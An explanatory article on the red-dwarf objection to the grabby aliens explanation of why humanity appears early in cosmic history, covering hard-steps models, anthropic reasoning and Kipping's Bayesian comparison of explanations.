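# The red-dwarf objection to the grabby aliens explanation of human earliness

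## Why humanity looks early, and how grabby aliens would explain it

The red-dwarf objection is a criticism of one argument for the existence of expanding alien civilizations. The economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors made that argument in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). They argued that humanity appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe, and that "grabby" civilizations would explain why. A grabby civilization expands steadily, visibly changes the space it controls, and prevents civilizations like ours from arising there. If such civilizations will soon fill the universe, civilizations like ours can only arise early, while there is still empty space.

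Critics answer that the surprise depends on red dwarfs, small dim stars that can last a thousand times as long as the Sun. Most of the later life that makes us look early would have to arise on planets around them. In the most recent paper to make this objection, *Solar Hegemony* (2025), the astronomer David Kipping concluded that red dwarfs are unlikely to host observers like ourselves.

Both sides use "human earliness" to mean that our date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, falls very early among all the dates at which one would expect advanced life to appear. Working out those other dates requires some facts about stars and a model of evolution.

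### Red dwarfs and their lifetimes

A red dwarf, or M dwarf, has roughly 0.08 to 0.6 times the mass of the Sun. LeBlanc, Johns and colleagues (2026), in *The Solar Neighborhood LVI*, catalogued 3,352 red-dwarf systems within about 80 light years of us. They report that red dwarfs make up 75 percent of all stars in the neighbourhood, and presume that the share is much the same in the rest of the Milky Way and in other galaxies.

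The Sun will burn hydrogen for about 10 billion years. A smaller star has less fuel but burns it far more slowly. A small star's brightness is roughly proportional to the cube of its mass, so a star with a tenth of the Sun's mass has a tenth of the fuel, burns it at a thousandth of the rate, and should last 100 times as long. It actually lasts even longer, because the Sun can burn only the hydrogen in its core, while stars below about a quarter of its mass mix throughout and can burn nearly all of theirs, as Adams and Laughlin explained in *A Dying Universe* (1996).

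*The Habitability of Planets Orbiting M-dwarf Stars* (2016) puts the lifetime of a star of 0.1 solar masses at 12 trillion years, while the formula Kipping uses gives about 6.7 trillion. The variation among red dwarfs matters much more here than this disagreement. By the same formula, a star of 0.25 solar masses lasts about 970 billion years and one of 0.6 solar masses only about 45 billion. Some red dwarfs therefore live four or five times as long as the Sun, and others live hundreds of times as long.

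*Living With a Red Dwarf* (2023) points out that the universe is too young for any red dwarf to have left the main sequence, the phase in which a star burns hydrogen in its core. Kipping estimates that the era of shining stars will last about 10 trillion years in total, which puts us in roughly the first 0.1 percent of it. If planets stay habitable for as long as their stars shine, nearly all habitable time lies in the future, and nearly all of it is on planets around red dwarfs.

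### Hard steps

Besides habitable time, the argument depends on a model that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) retrace and criticise it in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life, although there is no obvious reason for evolution to take about as long as a star lasts. If intelligent observers typically evolved much faster than stars age, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter thought the best explanation was that they typically need far longer than a star lasts. Almost every planet would then fail to produce them, and the rare planets that succeeded would tend to do so late in their habitable period.

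A hard step is an evolutionary step whose expected waiting time is much longer than the time a planet stays habitable. By Mills and colleagues' count, the most frequently proposed hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, many-celled animals and *Homo sapiens*.

The mathematics is short. Let a step take *a* years on average, and let the planet stay habitable for *T* years, with *a* much larger than *T*. The chance of completing the step in time is then about *T*/*a*. For *n* such steps in a row the chance is about

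Tⁿ / (n! · a₁ · a₂ · … · aₙ)

Each step contributes one factor of *T*/*a*, and the *n*! appears because the steps must happen in order within a single window. The difficulties of the steps determine how small the chance is, but they cancel when we compare two planets, leaving only *T* to the power *n*. Researchers have also used this rule since 1953 for cancer, where a cell must collect several improbable mutations, typically six or seven, within the organism's lifetime.

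A planet that stays habitable for 1,000 billion years has 200 times as long to produce a civilization as one that stays habitable for 5 billion, which is roughly Earth's total. With one hard step, the longer-lived planet is 200 times as likely to produce one. With three it is 8 million times as likely, and with six it is 200⁶, or 6.4 × 10¹³, times as likely. Long-lived stars could therefore host most civilizations even if they were uncommon or their planets were not very hospitable.

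The power law holds only while the probability is small, since no probability can exceed 1. Suppose that each of six steps takes 100 billion years on average. These steps are hard on the 5-billion-year planet, but life on the 1,000-billion-year planet completes all six with a probability of about 93 percent. The ratio between the two planets' probabilities is then about 45 billion, some 1,400 times smaller than the power law would give. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, an independent rebuilding of the 2021 calculation, uses a formula that levels off as the probability approaches 1.

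Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter, but they propose that there may have been no hard steps at all. Complex cells and animals may have appeared when they did because Earth's surface had only then become fit for them, not because they were improbable. If so, lasting 200 times as long does little to raise a planet's chance of producing advanced life, and much of the earliness puzzle goes away whether or not red dwarfs can host such life.

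### Equation 1

Hanson and colleagues combine stars and steps in a single formula, the first numbered equation of their paper. It gives the relative number of civilizations, α(*t*), that appear at each date *t* after the Big Bang, on the assumption that no civilization gets in another's way:

α(t) = q ∫ (t − b)ⁿ⁻¹ · ϱ(b) · [H(L̄) − H(t − b)] db

For a given date *t*, the integral adds up what each earlier generation of stars contributes. It runs over *b*, the birth date of a star, from the earliest date that still matters (zero or *t* − L̄, whichever is later) to *t*. Each generation's contribution depends on three factors.

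- ϱ(*b*) is the rate at which stars suitable for life formed at date *b*. In the paper's standard case it peaks 12 billion years after the Big Bang and then dies away over a few tens of billions of years.
- (*t* − *b*)ⁿ⁻¹ is the hard-steps rule. A planet born at *b* has age *t* − *b*, and if the chance of having finished by a given age grows as the *n*-th power, the rate of finishing at that age grows as the power *n* − 1.
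- H(L̄) − H(*t* − *b*) is the share of planets that are still habitable at that age. *H* describes how planet lifetimes are distributed, and L̄ is the maximum habitable lifetime, the longest time any planet can stay suitable for advanced life.

The constant *q* only makes the total come to 1.

For *H*, the paper approximates the number of planets with lifetimes up to *L* as growing with the square root of *L*. This follows because the number of stars above a given mass *m* goes roughly as *m* to the power −1.5, and a star's lifetime goes roughly as *m* to the power −3. The paper leaves the maximum lifetime L̄ open, from 5 billion years up to about 20,000 billion, its figure for the longest-lived stars.

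The formula puts most advanced life in the far future because long-lived planets are numerous and a planet's chance of producing a civilization grows as the *n*-th power of its lifetime. The late civilizations arise on old planets. Late-forming stars have little to do with it, since star formation is nearly over within 50 billion years. In Equation 1, planets with lifetimes up to *L* produce a share (*L*/L̄)ⁿ⁺⁰·⁵ of all civilizations. With *n* = 6, planets that last less than half of L̄ produce about 1 percent of civilizations, and longer-lived planets produce the other 99 percent. If L̄ is thousands of billions of years, those longer-lived planets orbit the smallest red dwarfs. Even with a single hard step (*n* = 1), planets in the upper half of the range produce about 65 percent.

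Equation 1 never levels off, so using it with L̄ at 20,000 billion years assumes that every hard step would take far longer than that on average. This strong assumption exaggerates how much the very longest-lived planets dominate if the steps are hard only by Earth's standards. We would still look early without it, because steps that take 100 billion years each would put most civilizations hundreds of billions of years after us, provided that the planets last.

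The paper's main result is that more than 99 percent of advanced life would appear after today, unless the power *n* is under 3 and the maximum habitable lifetime is under 50 billion years. Its middle estimate of *n* is 6, and the body of the paper gives less extreme figures for very short planet lifetimes. Nearly all earlier calculations of this kind left out the power law, and many found our date fairly ordinary or only somewhat early.

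### How a deadline would make our date ordinary

Equation 1 assumes that civilizations do not affect each other's chances of beginning. The grabby model drops that assumption. In this model, the chance that a grabby civilization begins in a given region of space rises as a power of the time since the Big Bang. Each grabby civilization then spreads in all directions at a fixed speed until it meets others. The space it takes never becomes empty again, and no civilization like ours can begin there.

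Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations now control 40 to 50 percent of the volume of the universe. In their account, we do not see these civilizations because they expand at more than half the speed of light. Their light travels only a little ahead of their frontier, so they already control most of the places where their approach could be seen.

The result is a deadline after which no new civilization like ours can appear. Red dwarfs may go on warming their planets for trillions of years, but grabby civilizations will have taken those planets by then. We should therefore compare our date only with dates before the deadline. In one of the paper's worked scenarios, with a power of 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of grabby civilizations begin between about 15 and 21 billion years after the Big Bang. Our date, 13.8 billion years, is only slightly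 early by comparison.

Some of this agreement comes from how the model's times are scaled. The scaling assumes that humanity's date is a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations begin, so our date could hardly have come out as extreme. The model adds a reason why no new grabby civilizations begin after a certain time. Other deadlines would have the same effect. For example, as the Center on Long-Term Risk observes, if the whole universe were to end in 5 billion years, our date would be typical whatever the values of *n* and L̄.

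### What it means to be a random draw

All of this assumes that we can treat ourselves as a random draw from some collection, and that an extreme draw counts against a theory. Competing rules for such reasoning differ on whether earliness is evidence of anything.

The organisers of a village raffle toss a coin to decide whether to sell ten tickets or a thousand. The tickets are numbered from 1, and each buyer gets one. If yours is number 7, is that evidence of how the coin landed?

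Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from all the observers who actually exist in your reference class, the group you count yourself among. If that group is all ticket holders, the chance that a random holder has number 7 is 1 in 10 in the small raffle and 1 in 1,000 in the large one, so holding number 7 favours the small raffle by 100 to 1.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from all possible observers, which favours hypotheses with more observers like you. The large raffle has 100 times as many ticket holders, so you are 100 times as likely to be in it. This exactly offsets the evidence that your low ticket number gives for the small raffle. Each raffle has one person with ticket 7, so the odds are even again.

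The choice of reference class can matter as much as the choice of rule. If you count yourself only among people with single-digit tickets, both raffles have nine such people, so even under SSA you learn nothing from your number about which raffle you are in.

The earliness argument compares a universe in which civilizations keep appearing for trillions of years with one in which a deadline stops new ones from appearing. Center on Long-Term Risk finds that Hanson and colleagues implicitly use the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which treats us as randomly chosen from a reference class, here observers in civilizations that are not grabby. On that reading, our early date is evidence for a deadline, because a randomly chosen observer is more likely to have an early date if there is one. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), however, an early date is not by itself evidence for a deadline.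 If the reference class includes only civilizations around Sun-like stars, our date is not particularly unusual.

The red-dwarf objection concerns which civilizations could exist, not whether humanity should be compared with all of them. If planets around red dwarfs cannot produce observers, most of the far-future civilizations that make humanity look early would never appear, even if grabby aliens set no deadline. Much or all of the surprise that grabby aliens would explain would then disappear.

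## The objection: red dwarfs may host no observers

The objection predates the grabby aliens theory. By 2016 astronomers were asking why we do not live around a red dwarf in the far future, and one suggested answer was that observers cannot live around red dwarfs. In a press release announcing their own explanation on the website Grabby Aliens (2021), Hanson and colleagues acknowledged that others had tried to explain our early date by supposing that long-lived planets do not stay habitable for long.

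Critics who think red dwarfs are bad for life make claims of different strengths. The mildest is that planets around red dwarfs do produce observers, but less often than planets around stars like the Sun. Even a hundredfold penalty of this kind would make little difference under the hard-steps rule. With six hard steps, that rule makes a planet that lasts 200 times as long about 64 trillion times as likely to produce a civilization.

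A mass cutoff is the stronger claim that no star below a certain mass, which Kipping writes as M_crit, ever hosts observers. This excludes the longest-lived stars completely, whatever the power law.

A habitable window, T_win in Kipping's notation, is a fixed period after a star forms during which its planets can produce observers. It is the same length for every planet and ends even if the star keeps shining for trillions of years, perhaps because the planet's geology shuts down. A short window rules out far-future civilizations as thoroughly as a cutoff does. But it applies equally to planets around all stars, so it doesn't explain why we live around a yellow star.

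### How odd is a yellow sun?

In *Relative Likelihood for Life as a Function of Cosmic Time* (2016), Loeb, Batista and Sloan calculated when life is most likely to exist. They combined the rate at which stars form, the number of stars of each mass, and the share of stars with an Earth-mass planet in the habitable zone, where a planet's surface could have liquid water. They counted each planet for as long as its star shines. Lacking better data, they assumed that stars of every mass are equally likely to have such a planet, and that each such planet is equally likely to have life.

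Loeb and colleagues calculated that life is most likely to occur about ten trillion years from now, near stars of about 0.1 solar masses, which put our own date in the earliest 0.1 percent. When they counted only stars close to the Sun's mass, the present was the most likely time. Including stars down to a quarter of the Sun's mass was enough to move the most likely time about a hundred times further into the future. They concluded that if life near the Sun is typical and not premature, the surroundings of low-mass stars must be hazardous to life. They also allowed that we might simply be a rare event.

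Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Wolf (2017), in *Why do we find ourselves around a yellow star instead of a red star?*, were more willing to accept that our place around a yellow star is a rare event. They used the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with a reference class of all beings able to understand modern scholarship. They weighted each type of star by its numbers and by the width of its habitable zone, which they put at 0.74 times the Earth-Sun distance for a yellow dwarf and 0.12 times for a red one. This gave odds of 0.16 for a red dwarf over a yellow one at the present time. When they also multiplied by the stars' lifetimes, the odds across all time were 160. They judged this a slight anomaly and compared it to having red hair, as roughly one person in a hundred does.

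These odds understate the anomaly because they compare one red dwarf with one yellow dwarf. Red dwarfs also outnumber yellow dwarfs by 11 to 1 in this calculation, which makes a randomly drawn observer even more likely to have a red sun. About 29 percent of observers at the present time have a yellow sun, but only about 1 in 1,800 do across all time, according to Haqq-Misra and colleagues' intermediate figures. The all-time share is somewhat too low because they gave every red dwarf a lifetime of ten trillion years, which only the smallest ones reach.

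They also suggested that far-future beings may be too different from us to belong to our reference class. Only the present-day comparison would then matter, and our having a yellow sun would not be surprising. But they were not sure that a 1-in-100 coincidence was a philosophically satisfying explanation, and said our yellow sun might instead be a sign that red-dwarf planets are difficult places for life.

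Kipping (2021), in *Formulation and Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox*, gave the puzzle its name and found another fault in the 2017 analysis, which had multiplied a star's chance of hosting observers directly by its lifetime. Suppose that an Earth around a Sun-like star has a 5 percent chance of becoming inhabited. If a red dwarf lives 100 times as long, direct multiplication gives an Earth there a 500 percent chance. Kipping instead used a formula that levels off at 1. If intelligent life arises at a constant rate λ on a planet that has time *T* available, the chance that it arises at all is 1 − e^(−λT). The share of inhabited planets that orbit Sun-like stars is then

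n_G(1 − e^(−λT_G)) / [n_G(1 − e^(−λT_G)) + n_M(1 − e^(−λT_M))]

Here n_G and n_M are the numbers of Sun-like stars and red dwarfs, and T_G and T_M are their average lifetimes. Kipping counted stars from 0.55 to 1.6 solar masses as Sun-like. Red dwarfs are about five times as numerous as Sun-like stars and last 651 billion years on average, compared with 31 billion for Sun-like stars.

If intelligence arises quickly wherever it can, it almost always appears on both kinds of planet, so the extra time makes no difference and about one inhabited planet in six orbits a Sun-like star. If intelligence is rare, the full difference in lifetimes counts and the share falls to about one in 100. Kipping doubted that intelligence arises quickly, partly because it took about 4.4 billion years on Earth and partly because, if intelligent life were common, it would be harder to explain why we see none. The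 correction therefore makes little difference in the case that matters most for hard steps, since multiplying by lifetime is nearly right when success is rare.

Kipping then asked how much less hospitable red dwarfs would have to be for Sun-like stars to host at least as many observers. If intelligence is rare, it would have to arise about 100 times more slowly on red-dwarf planets, or habitable planets would have to be about 100 times scarcer around red dwarfs. Alternatively, the time available on red-dwarf planets would have to be no more than about a fifth of that around Sun-like stars. Planet surveys had found no such scarcity, although they had hardly covered the smallest red dwarfs.

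These thresholds depend on treating the whole path from chemistry to intelligence as a single step. The number of steps matters a great deal if the steps are hard, although Kipping held that it was unimportant to the question. The average red dwarf in this calculation lives 21 times as long as the average Sun-like star, and that ratio is multiplied in once for each hard step. Going from one step to six therefore raises the penalty needed to offset red dwarfs' advantage from about 100 to about 400 million.

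### Kipping's test of the explanations

A coincidence of 1 in 100, or even 1 in 1,800, is grounds for rejecting a hypothesis only if a rival makes the same facts much more probable. Kipping's 2025 paper, *Solar Hegemony*, therefore compares several explanations by their Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by the probability under another.

The data are our date and the mass of our star. Kipping split their joint probability into the probability that an observer lives at our date and the probability that an observer at our date has a star of the Sun's mass.

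To estimate both, Kipping simulated a million stars. He drew each star's birth date from the history of star formation, extended into the future, and its mass from the known distribution of stellar masses. He then counted the stars that could host observers at intervals of 100 million years. A star counted if it was heavier than the cutoff and was still burning hydrogen after at least 3 billion years, the time Kipping allowed for observers to develop. Its planets also had to be within the habitable window.

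Kipping did not know the cutoff or the window in advance, so he gave each a prior, which assigns probabilities to its possible values before looking at the data. He treated every cutoff from 0.08 solar masses, the mass of the smallest possible star, up to the Sun's mass as equally likely. The window could be anything from the present age of the Earth to 10 trillion years, with equal probability for each tenfold range. A hypothesis's evidence is the average probability it gives the data over all the values its prior allows, so the evidence is low if the hypothesis explains the data for only a few of those values.

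Kipping reports the scores as base-10 logarithms, so a difference of 1 means a factor of ten. The score for luck below comes from the Bayes factor of 1,597 between a cutoff and luck.

| Hypothesis | Log evidence | Times better than luck |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff, with the window fixed at 10 billion years | −1.3070 | about 2,050 |
| Cutoff and window, both free to vary | −1.4158 | about 1,600 |
| Cutoff alone | −1.4160 | about 1,600 |
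| Window alone | −2.9305 | about 49 |
| Universe-wide deadline | −3.2563 | about 23 |
| Luck | −4.62 | 1 |

If luck is the explanation, every star can host observers for as long as it shines, and we just happen to be early and to have a yellow sun. A cutoff makes the data about 1,600 times as probable as luck does. A window alone makes the data about 33 times less probable than the joint model does, in which both the cutoff and the window can vary. A window can explain why we are early, since with a 10-billion-year window, no new observers would appear after about 70 billion years from the Big Bang, when the planets of the last stars fail. But red dwarfs would still be the most common hosts until then, so a window alone doesn't explain our yellow sun.

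Kipping prefers the version with a 10-billion-year window, which agrees with one geophysical estimate of how long a planet like Earth stays active. It did only slightly better than the alternatives, and Kipping admits to more or less engineering that result by fixing the window at its best value. This version is mainly useful for giving the most cautious limit on the cutoff, which is above 0.34 solar masses with about 95 percent probability (2 sigma). That would rule out some two thirds of all stars, though not the larger red dwarfs. At about 68 percent probability (1 sigma), the limit rises to 0.74 solar masses, which rules out every red dwarf and many of the orange stars, whose masses are between those of red dwarfs and the Sun.

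### A mass cutoff against a deadline

Kipping also tested a deadline after which no observers can emerge anywhere, and named grabby aliens as one possible cause. The test placed the deadline less than 310 billion years after the Big Bang at 2 sigma. The scores in the table favor a cutoff over a deadline by a factor of about 69, and a deadline over luck by a factor of about 23.

A deadline removes red dwarfs' advantage in lifetime but not in numbers. Red dwarfs outnumber other stars about five to one, so an observer before the deadline is still more likely to live around one. The deadline therefore improves on luck only by explaining our date. A cutoff, meaning a minimum stellar mass for hosting observers, removes the advantage in numbers too. Excluding all red dwarfs makes a Sun-like star about six times as probable for an observer at our date, and a cutoff closer to the Sun's mass raises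 that probability further.

This result is weaker evidence against grabby aliens than the factor of 69 suggests. If red dwarfs host observers, our star's mass is equally improbable with or without a deadline. That mass is evidence for a cutoff, and it bears on grabby aliens only because a cutoff may leave less of our earliness for a deadline to explain. A cutoff and a deadline could also both exist, but Kipping did not test them together.

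Much of the cutoff's success also comes from values high enough to exclude some orange stars as well as red dwarfs. With a cutoff alone, the 2-sigma lower limit is 0.59 solar masses, roughly the top of the red-dwarf range. Cutoffs below that mass make up 55 percent of Kipping's starting range but have less than 5 percent of the probability once the data are included. As a group, they explain the data about a twelfth as well as the full range does. That is still about 130 times as well as luck does, but only about 6 times as well as the deadline does. The full factor of 69 over the deadline depends on taking seriously the possibility that many orange stars are barren too, but most of the physical worries about red dwarfs do not apply to the larger orange stars.

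The deadline hypothesis's score also depends on the range of dates its prior allowed, which Kipping does not state. If the range ran to trillions of years, much of the prior probability would fall on deadlines too late to make our date typical. The grabby model puts the deadline within a few tens of billions of years, and the hypothesis would probably score better with a prior concentrated there.

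### Hard steps and prior odds

The test leaves out the hard-steps power law. In the simulation, a star that has burned for 3 billion years is as likely to host observers as one that has burned for 3 trillion. With several hard steps, a civilization would be far more likely to appear at that moment on the older star's planet. Including the power law would make luck an even less plausible explanation of our early date, because more of the expected observers would live in the far future. A low cutoff would also do less to explain our date, since the longest-lived stars above it would host most of the expected observers. Hanson and colleagues' reply relies on this effect.

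The test also doesn't measure how probable each hypothesis was before the data came in. A Bayes factor measures how far the data should shift someone's opinion, but their final opinion also depends on their initial one. Kipping acknowledges that someone might consider a universe in which every kind of star has observers far more probable from the start, because it would contain many more observers, and that a strong enough preference of this kind could outweigh the factor of 1,600. Kipping regards such a preference as close to dogma, since almost no data could overturn it, and leaves the choice of prior odds to philosophers.

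The self-indication assumption (SIA) includes this preference. Suppose two universes contain the same number of civilizations at our date around stars like ours, but one also contains a vast number around red dwarfs. SIA favours the more crowded universe in proportion to its extra observers, and our finding ourselves early and under a yellow sun counts against it by the same proportion. The two effects cancel, as they did in the raffle, so Kipping's data would give no reason to think red dwarfs host no observers. By the same reasoning, our early date is not evidence for grabby aliens, so anyone who rejects Kipping's cutoff on these grounds must also give up that argument for them.

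### The exchange of 2024

Loeb and Kipping had already used the red-dwarf argument against grabby aliens the year before *Solar Hegemony* came out. Loeb's essay *Where Are the Grabby Aliens?* appeared on August 16, 2024, according to his list of essays at the Center for Astrophysics. Kipping made similar criticisms in a video at about the same time. Hanson quoted both at some length and answered them in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias.

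In the video, Kipping's "far simpler hypothesis" was that creatures like us do not develop around red dwarfs, and that civilizations for some reason do not become aggressive expanders. The first part would explain both why we orbit a star like the Sun and why we appeared so early. Kipping also doubted that there were any hard steps, and suggested that intelligence may be inevitable on a planet like ours given a few billion years.

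Hanson mainly objected to the second part. The observable universe has around 10²⁴ stars. If intelligence is nearly inevitable on planets like Earth, and such planets are not extremely rare, then a huge number of civilizations must exist, and the chance that any one of them expands visibly must be tiny for us to see none. Hanson finds that hard to believe, because rough engineering calculations suggest that interstellar colonization is possible and the pressures to expand seem obvious. He finds it easier to believe that life almost always gets stuck early on.

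Kipping's doubts about hard steps are also in tension with the Red Sky Paradox. The 2021 formula implies that if intelligence nearly always arises within a few billion years, about one civilization in six has a Sun-like star, so our having one needs little explanation. Our early date would also need little explanation, because much of the earliness puzzle depends on hard steps. The red-dwarf objection matters most if there are hard steps, and it is compatible with them.

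Both critics also objected to the claim that grabby aliens expand at high speeds. Kipping thought no experiment could refute it, and Loeb thought the energy and shielding required were unrealistic. Hanson replied that the high speed is inferred from the fact that we don't see any such aliens, and that civilizations millions of years ahead of us could probably reach it. This dispute is about why we see no aliens, and the earliness puzzle does not depend on it.

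Hanson conceded that planets around small stars face more obstacles, and that it is "modestly surprising" to find ourselves around a star as big as the Sun. "Modestly" is about right if there is a deadline, because the only advantage red dwarfs then have is that there are more of them. Loeb suggested that small stars might not host life for long. Hanson answered that this was possible but far from obvious, because planets covered by oceans might escape most of the problems.

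## The authors' reply and what it assumes

The 2021 paper had already addressed the idea that small stars are poor hosts for life. Hanson and colleagues recalculated humanity's rank, meaning the share of all civilizations that would appear before us if there were no deadline, under two restrictions. One was a lower maximum habitable lifetime L̄, which excludes longer-lived planets. The other was a penalty on small stars, which multiplies the number of stars of mass *m*, in solar masses, by *m*³. A star with half the Sun's mass then counts an eighth as much, and one with a tenth of the Sun's mass counts a thousandth as much.

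With six hard steps and a limit of 10 billion years, our rank was under 10.6 percent, whatever they assumed about the penalty and how quickly star formation declines. With three steps and a limit of 15 billion years, it was under 10 percent. With two steps and a limit of 20 billion years, it was at most 8.4 percent without the penalty and 12.4 percent with it. When L̄ was over a trillion years, our rank was below 1 percent in every version without the penalty. With the penalty, it was also below 1 percent if *n* was above 1.5.

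We still look somewhat early under a 10-billion-year limit because, in the paper's standard case, the average suitable star forms about 16 billion years after the Big Bang. Life that needs six hard steps also tends to finish them late in its planet's habitable period.

Hanson and colleagues call a rank of about 10 percent surprisingly early and stress how strict these limits on planet lifetimes are. But a one-in-ten coincidence needs little explanation, and a deadline could make a date like ours only several times more probable, which is weak evidence for civilizations that fill the universe. If the limits hold, the critics are right that most of the surprise is gone, so the reply depends on showing that such limits are implausible.

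### Why a penalty on small stars is too weak

The penalty changes the share of civilizations on planets with lifetimes up to *L* from (*L*/L̄)ⁿ⁺⁰·⁵ to (*L*/L̄)ⁿ⁻⁰·⁵, which has the same effect as removing one hard step. With *n* = 6, planets in the lower half of the range of lifetimes produce about 2 percent of civilizations instead of 1 percent.

To stop the longest-lived planets from dominating at *n* = 6, the penalty would need an exponent of about 19.5 instead of 3. A star with half the Sun's mass would then count about 1/740,000 as much as it would without the penalty. Hanson and colleagues therefore conclude that favouring heavier stars is not enough, and that critics must exclude small stars almost completely.

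A penalty on each hard step would answer the objection better than the paper's penalty, which applies once per star, as if habitable planets were just scarcer around small stars. If conditions around small stars slowed evolution, they would slow every hard step. Making each of six steps take ten times as long would cut a planet's chance of completing them all by a factor of a million.

A planet that lasts *k* times as long would lose its advantage only if each step also took *k* times as long. Evolution would have to run one or two thousand times more slowly around the smallest red dwarfs than around the Sun, but only four or five times more slowly around the largest. Hanson and colleagues mention that planets may differ in how much life they hold and how fast its metabolism runs, but they do not include such a slowdown in their ranks.

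### What a mass cutoff leaves behind

Critics usually state the objection in terms of stellar mass, while the reply uses planet lifetimes. Neither side has published a conversion, but the formula Kipping uses for stellar lifetimes makes one possible. Between a quarter and three quarters of the Sun's mass, a star of *m* solar masses lasts 7.6 × *m*<sup>−3.5</sup> billion years. Stars of 0.34, 0.6 and 0.7 solar masses therefore last about 330, 45 and 26 billion years.

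The ranks below are also new calculations, not figures from either paper. They use Equation 1 with the 2021 paper's standard history of star formation and no penalty on small stars. The first three rows assume that planets stay habitable for as long as their stars shine. The last row assumes that every planet stops being habitable after 10 billion years.

| What can host observers | Longest habitable lifetime (billion years) | Our rank, *n* = 1 | *n* = 3 | *n* = 6 |
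|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars above 0.34 solar masses | 330 | 2% | 0.002% | under 0.0001% |
| Stars above 0.6 solar masses | 45 | 10% | 0.5% | 0.006% |
| Stars above 0.7 solar masses | 26 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Any star, for 10 billion years | 10 | 20% | 9% | 5% |

Excluding only red dwarfs leaves orange dwarfs, whose planets could last up to 45 billion years. We are then only mildly early if there is one hard step, but among the first 0.5% of civilizations if there are three and the first 0.01% if there are six. The smallest percentages are somewhat too extreme if the steps are hard only by Earth's standards, because Equation 1 never levels off.

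When *n* is 3 or more, then, the objection requires both barren red dwarfs and a habitable window short enough that planets around orange dwarfs become uninhabitable long before their stars die. Without the short window, the mass cutoff would have to be much higher. Limiting the longest lifetime to 15 billion years, for example, takes a cutoff of about 0.85 solar masses, which also excludes most orange dwarfs.

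This changes the roles of the two parts of Kipping's preferred explanation. In Kipping's test, which left out the power law, adding a 10-billion-year window to the cutoff hardly improved the fit. With several hard steps, the window explains most of why we appeared when we did, and the cutoff mainly explains why our sun is not red. Such a window is plausible, since the geological estimates Kipping cites run from about 5 to 10 billion years.

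### Must life follow Earth's path?

Second, Hanson and colleagues argue that the critics assume advanced life can arise only in roughly the way it did on Earth. The usual worries about red-dwarf planets include flares, too little early ultraviolet light, the loss of atmospheres, and tidal locking, in which one side of a planet always faces its star. These differences from Earth make it harder for advanced life to arise as it did here, but they rule it out only if it can't arise in another way.

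The main counterexample in the 2021 paper is again the planet covered by oceans. Hanson and colleagues note that a large fraction of planets seem to be ocean worlds and that Earth was probably one for a long time. They also mention binary stars and brown dwarfs (objects too small to burn hydrogen as stars do) as possible settings for life.

The power law strengthens this argument. With three hard steps, a planet that lasts 200 times as long as Earth is 8 million times as likely to produce a civilization, all else equal. Even if only one in 100,000 red-dwarf planets offered a workable path to civilization, those few could still produce most of the civilizations in the universe. The critics therefore need an obstacle that rules out almost every red-dwarf planet.

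However, other habitats may not lead to civilizations, because their path may include more hard steps than ours, or an impossible one. Using fire could be such a step. Mills and colleagues cite an estimate that burning in open air needs at least 88 percent of today's oxygen level, and a species confined to water could not use fire at any oxygen level. If technology requires fire, an ocean world could be full of life and never produce a civilization.

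If most observers live on ocean worlds around red dwarfs, then our dry land and yellow sun are unusual and need explaining too. A deadline would explain why we appeared when we did, but not why we have dry land.

### How many hard steps were there?

How early we look depends on the number of hard steps, *n*, as well as on planet lifetimes. Hanson and colleagues estimate *n* from two periods in Earth's history. If all the hard steps happened on Earth, within a habitable period of 5.4 billion years, then each step takes 5.4/(*n* + 1) billion years on average, and so does the time left over after the last one. Earth has about 1.1 billion years left before complex life becomes impossible, which gives *n* = 3.9. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which gives *n* = 12.5, with a range of 5.7 to 26 because that date is uncertain. From these figures they take 6 as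 a middle estimate and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

The time remaining in the habitable period is weak evidence about the number of hard steps. If *n* hard steps all happen within that period, the probability density for the last one occurring a fraction *x* of the way through is *n*·*x*ⁿ⁻¹. We arrived about 80 percent of the way through, where the density for *n* = 4 or 5 is only about twice that for *n* = 1.

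Life's early appearance is stronger evidence for a high *n*, but only if the origin of life was a hard step. In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, Watson (2025) points out that life may begin fairly easily in the right environment, or may have come to Earth from elsewhere.

Watson keeps the hard-steps model but adds the time Earth took to respond to each step. Microbes began producing oxygen roughly half a billion years before it built up in the atmosphere. More than a billion years then passed between the first complex cells and the rise of animals. These delays use up much of the habitable period, and the model suggests only two or three hard steps once they are included.

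In a reassessment published in *Science Advances* in February 2025, Mills and colleagues propose that there were no hard steps in human evolution. Researchers usually identify hard steps as events that happened only once, reasoning that an improbable event is unlikely to happen twice. Mills and colleagues answer that an event may look unique because the other lineages in which it happened died out, or because the first species to manage it prevented others from doing the same.

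They give the example of an amoeba, *Paulinella*, whose ancestors took in photosynthetic bacteria about 100 million years ago. The ancestors of plants had done much the same thing at least 900 million years earlier. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know that this step happened twice.

They explain when humans appeared by the history of oxygen. People need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and Earth's atmosphere has reliably held that much for only the last 9 percent of its history. But the rise of oxygen could itself have been improbable, and they acknowledge that there would then still be hard steps, though geological ones. The five most popular candidates for hard steps are also spaced fairly evenly through Earth's history, as Carter's model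 predicts.

Telescopes may be able to settle some of this. Mills and colleagues expect that, if there were no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres would be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Watson thinks astronomers will probably find no such atmospheres.

A low *n* weakens Hanson and colleagues' reply but does not defeat it. Even with a single hard step, we are in the first 1 percent if red-dwarf planets stay habitable for trillions of years. But just excluding red dwarfs then raises our rank to about 10 percent, even if we don't also assume a short habitable window.

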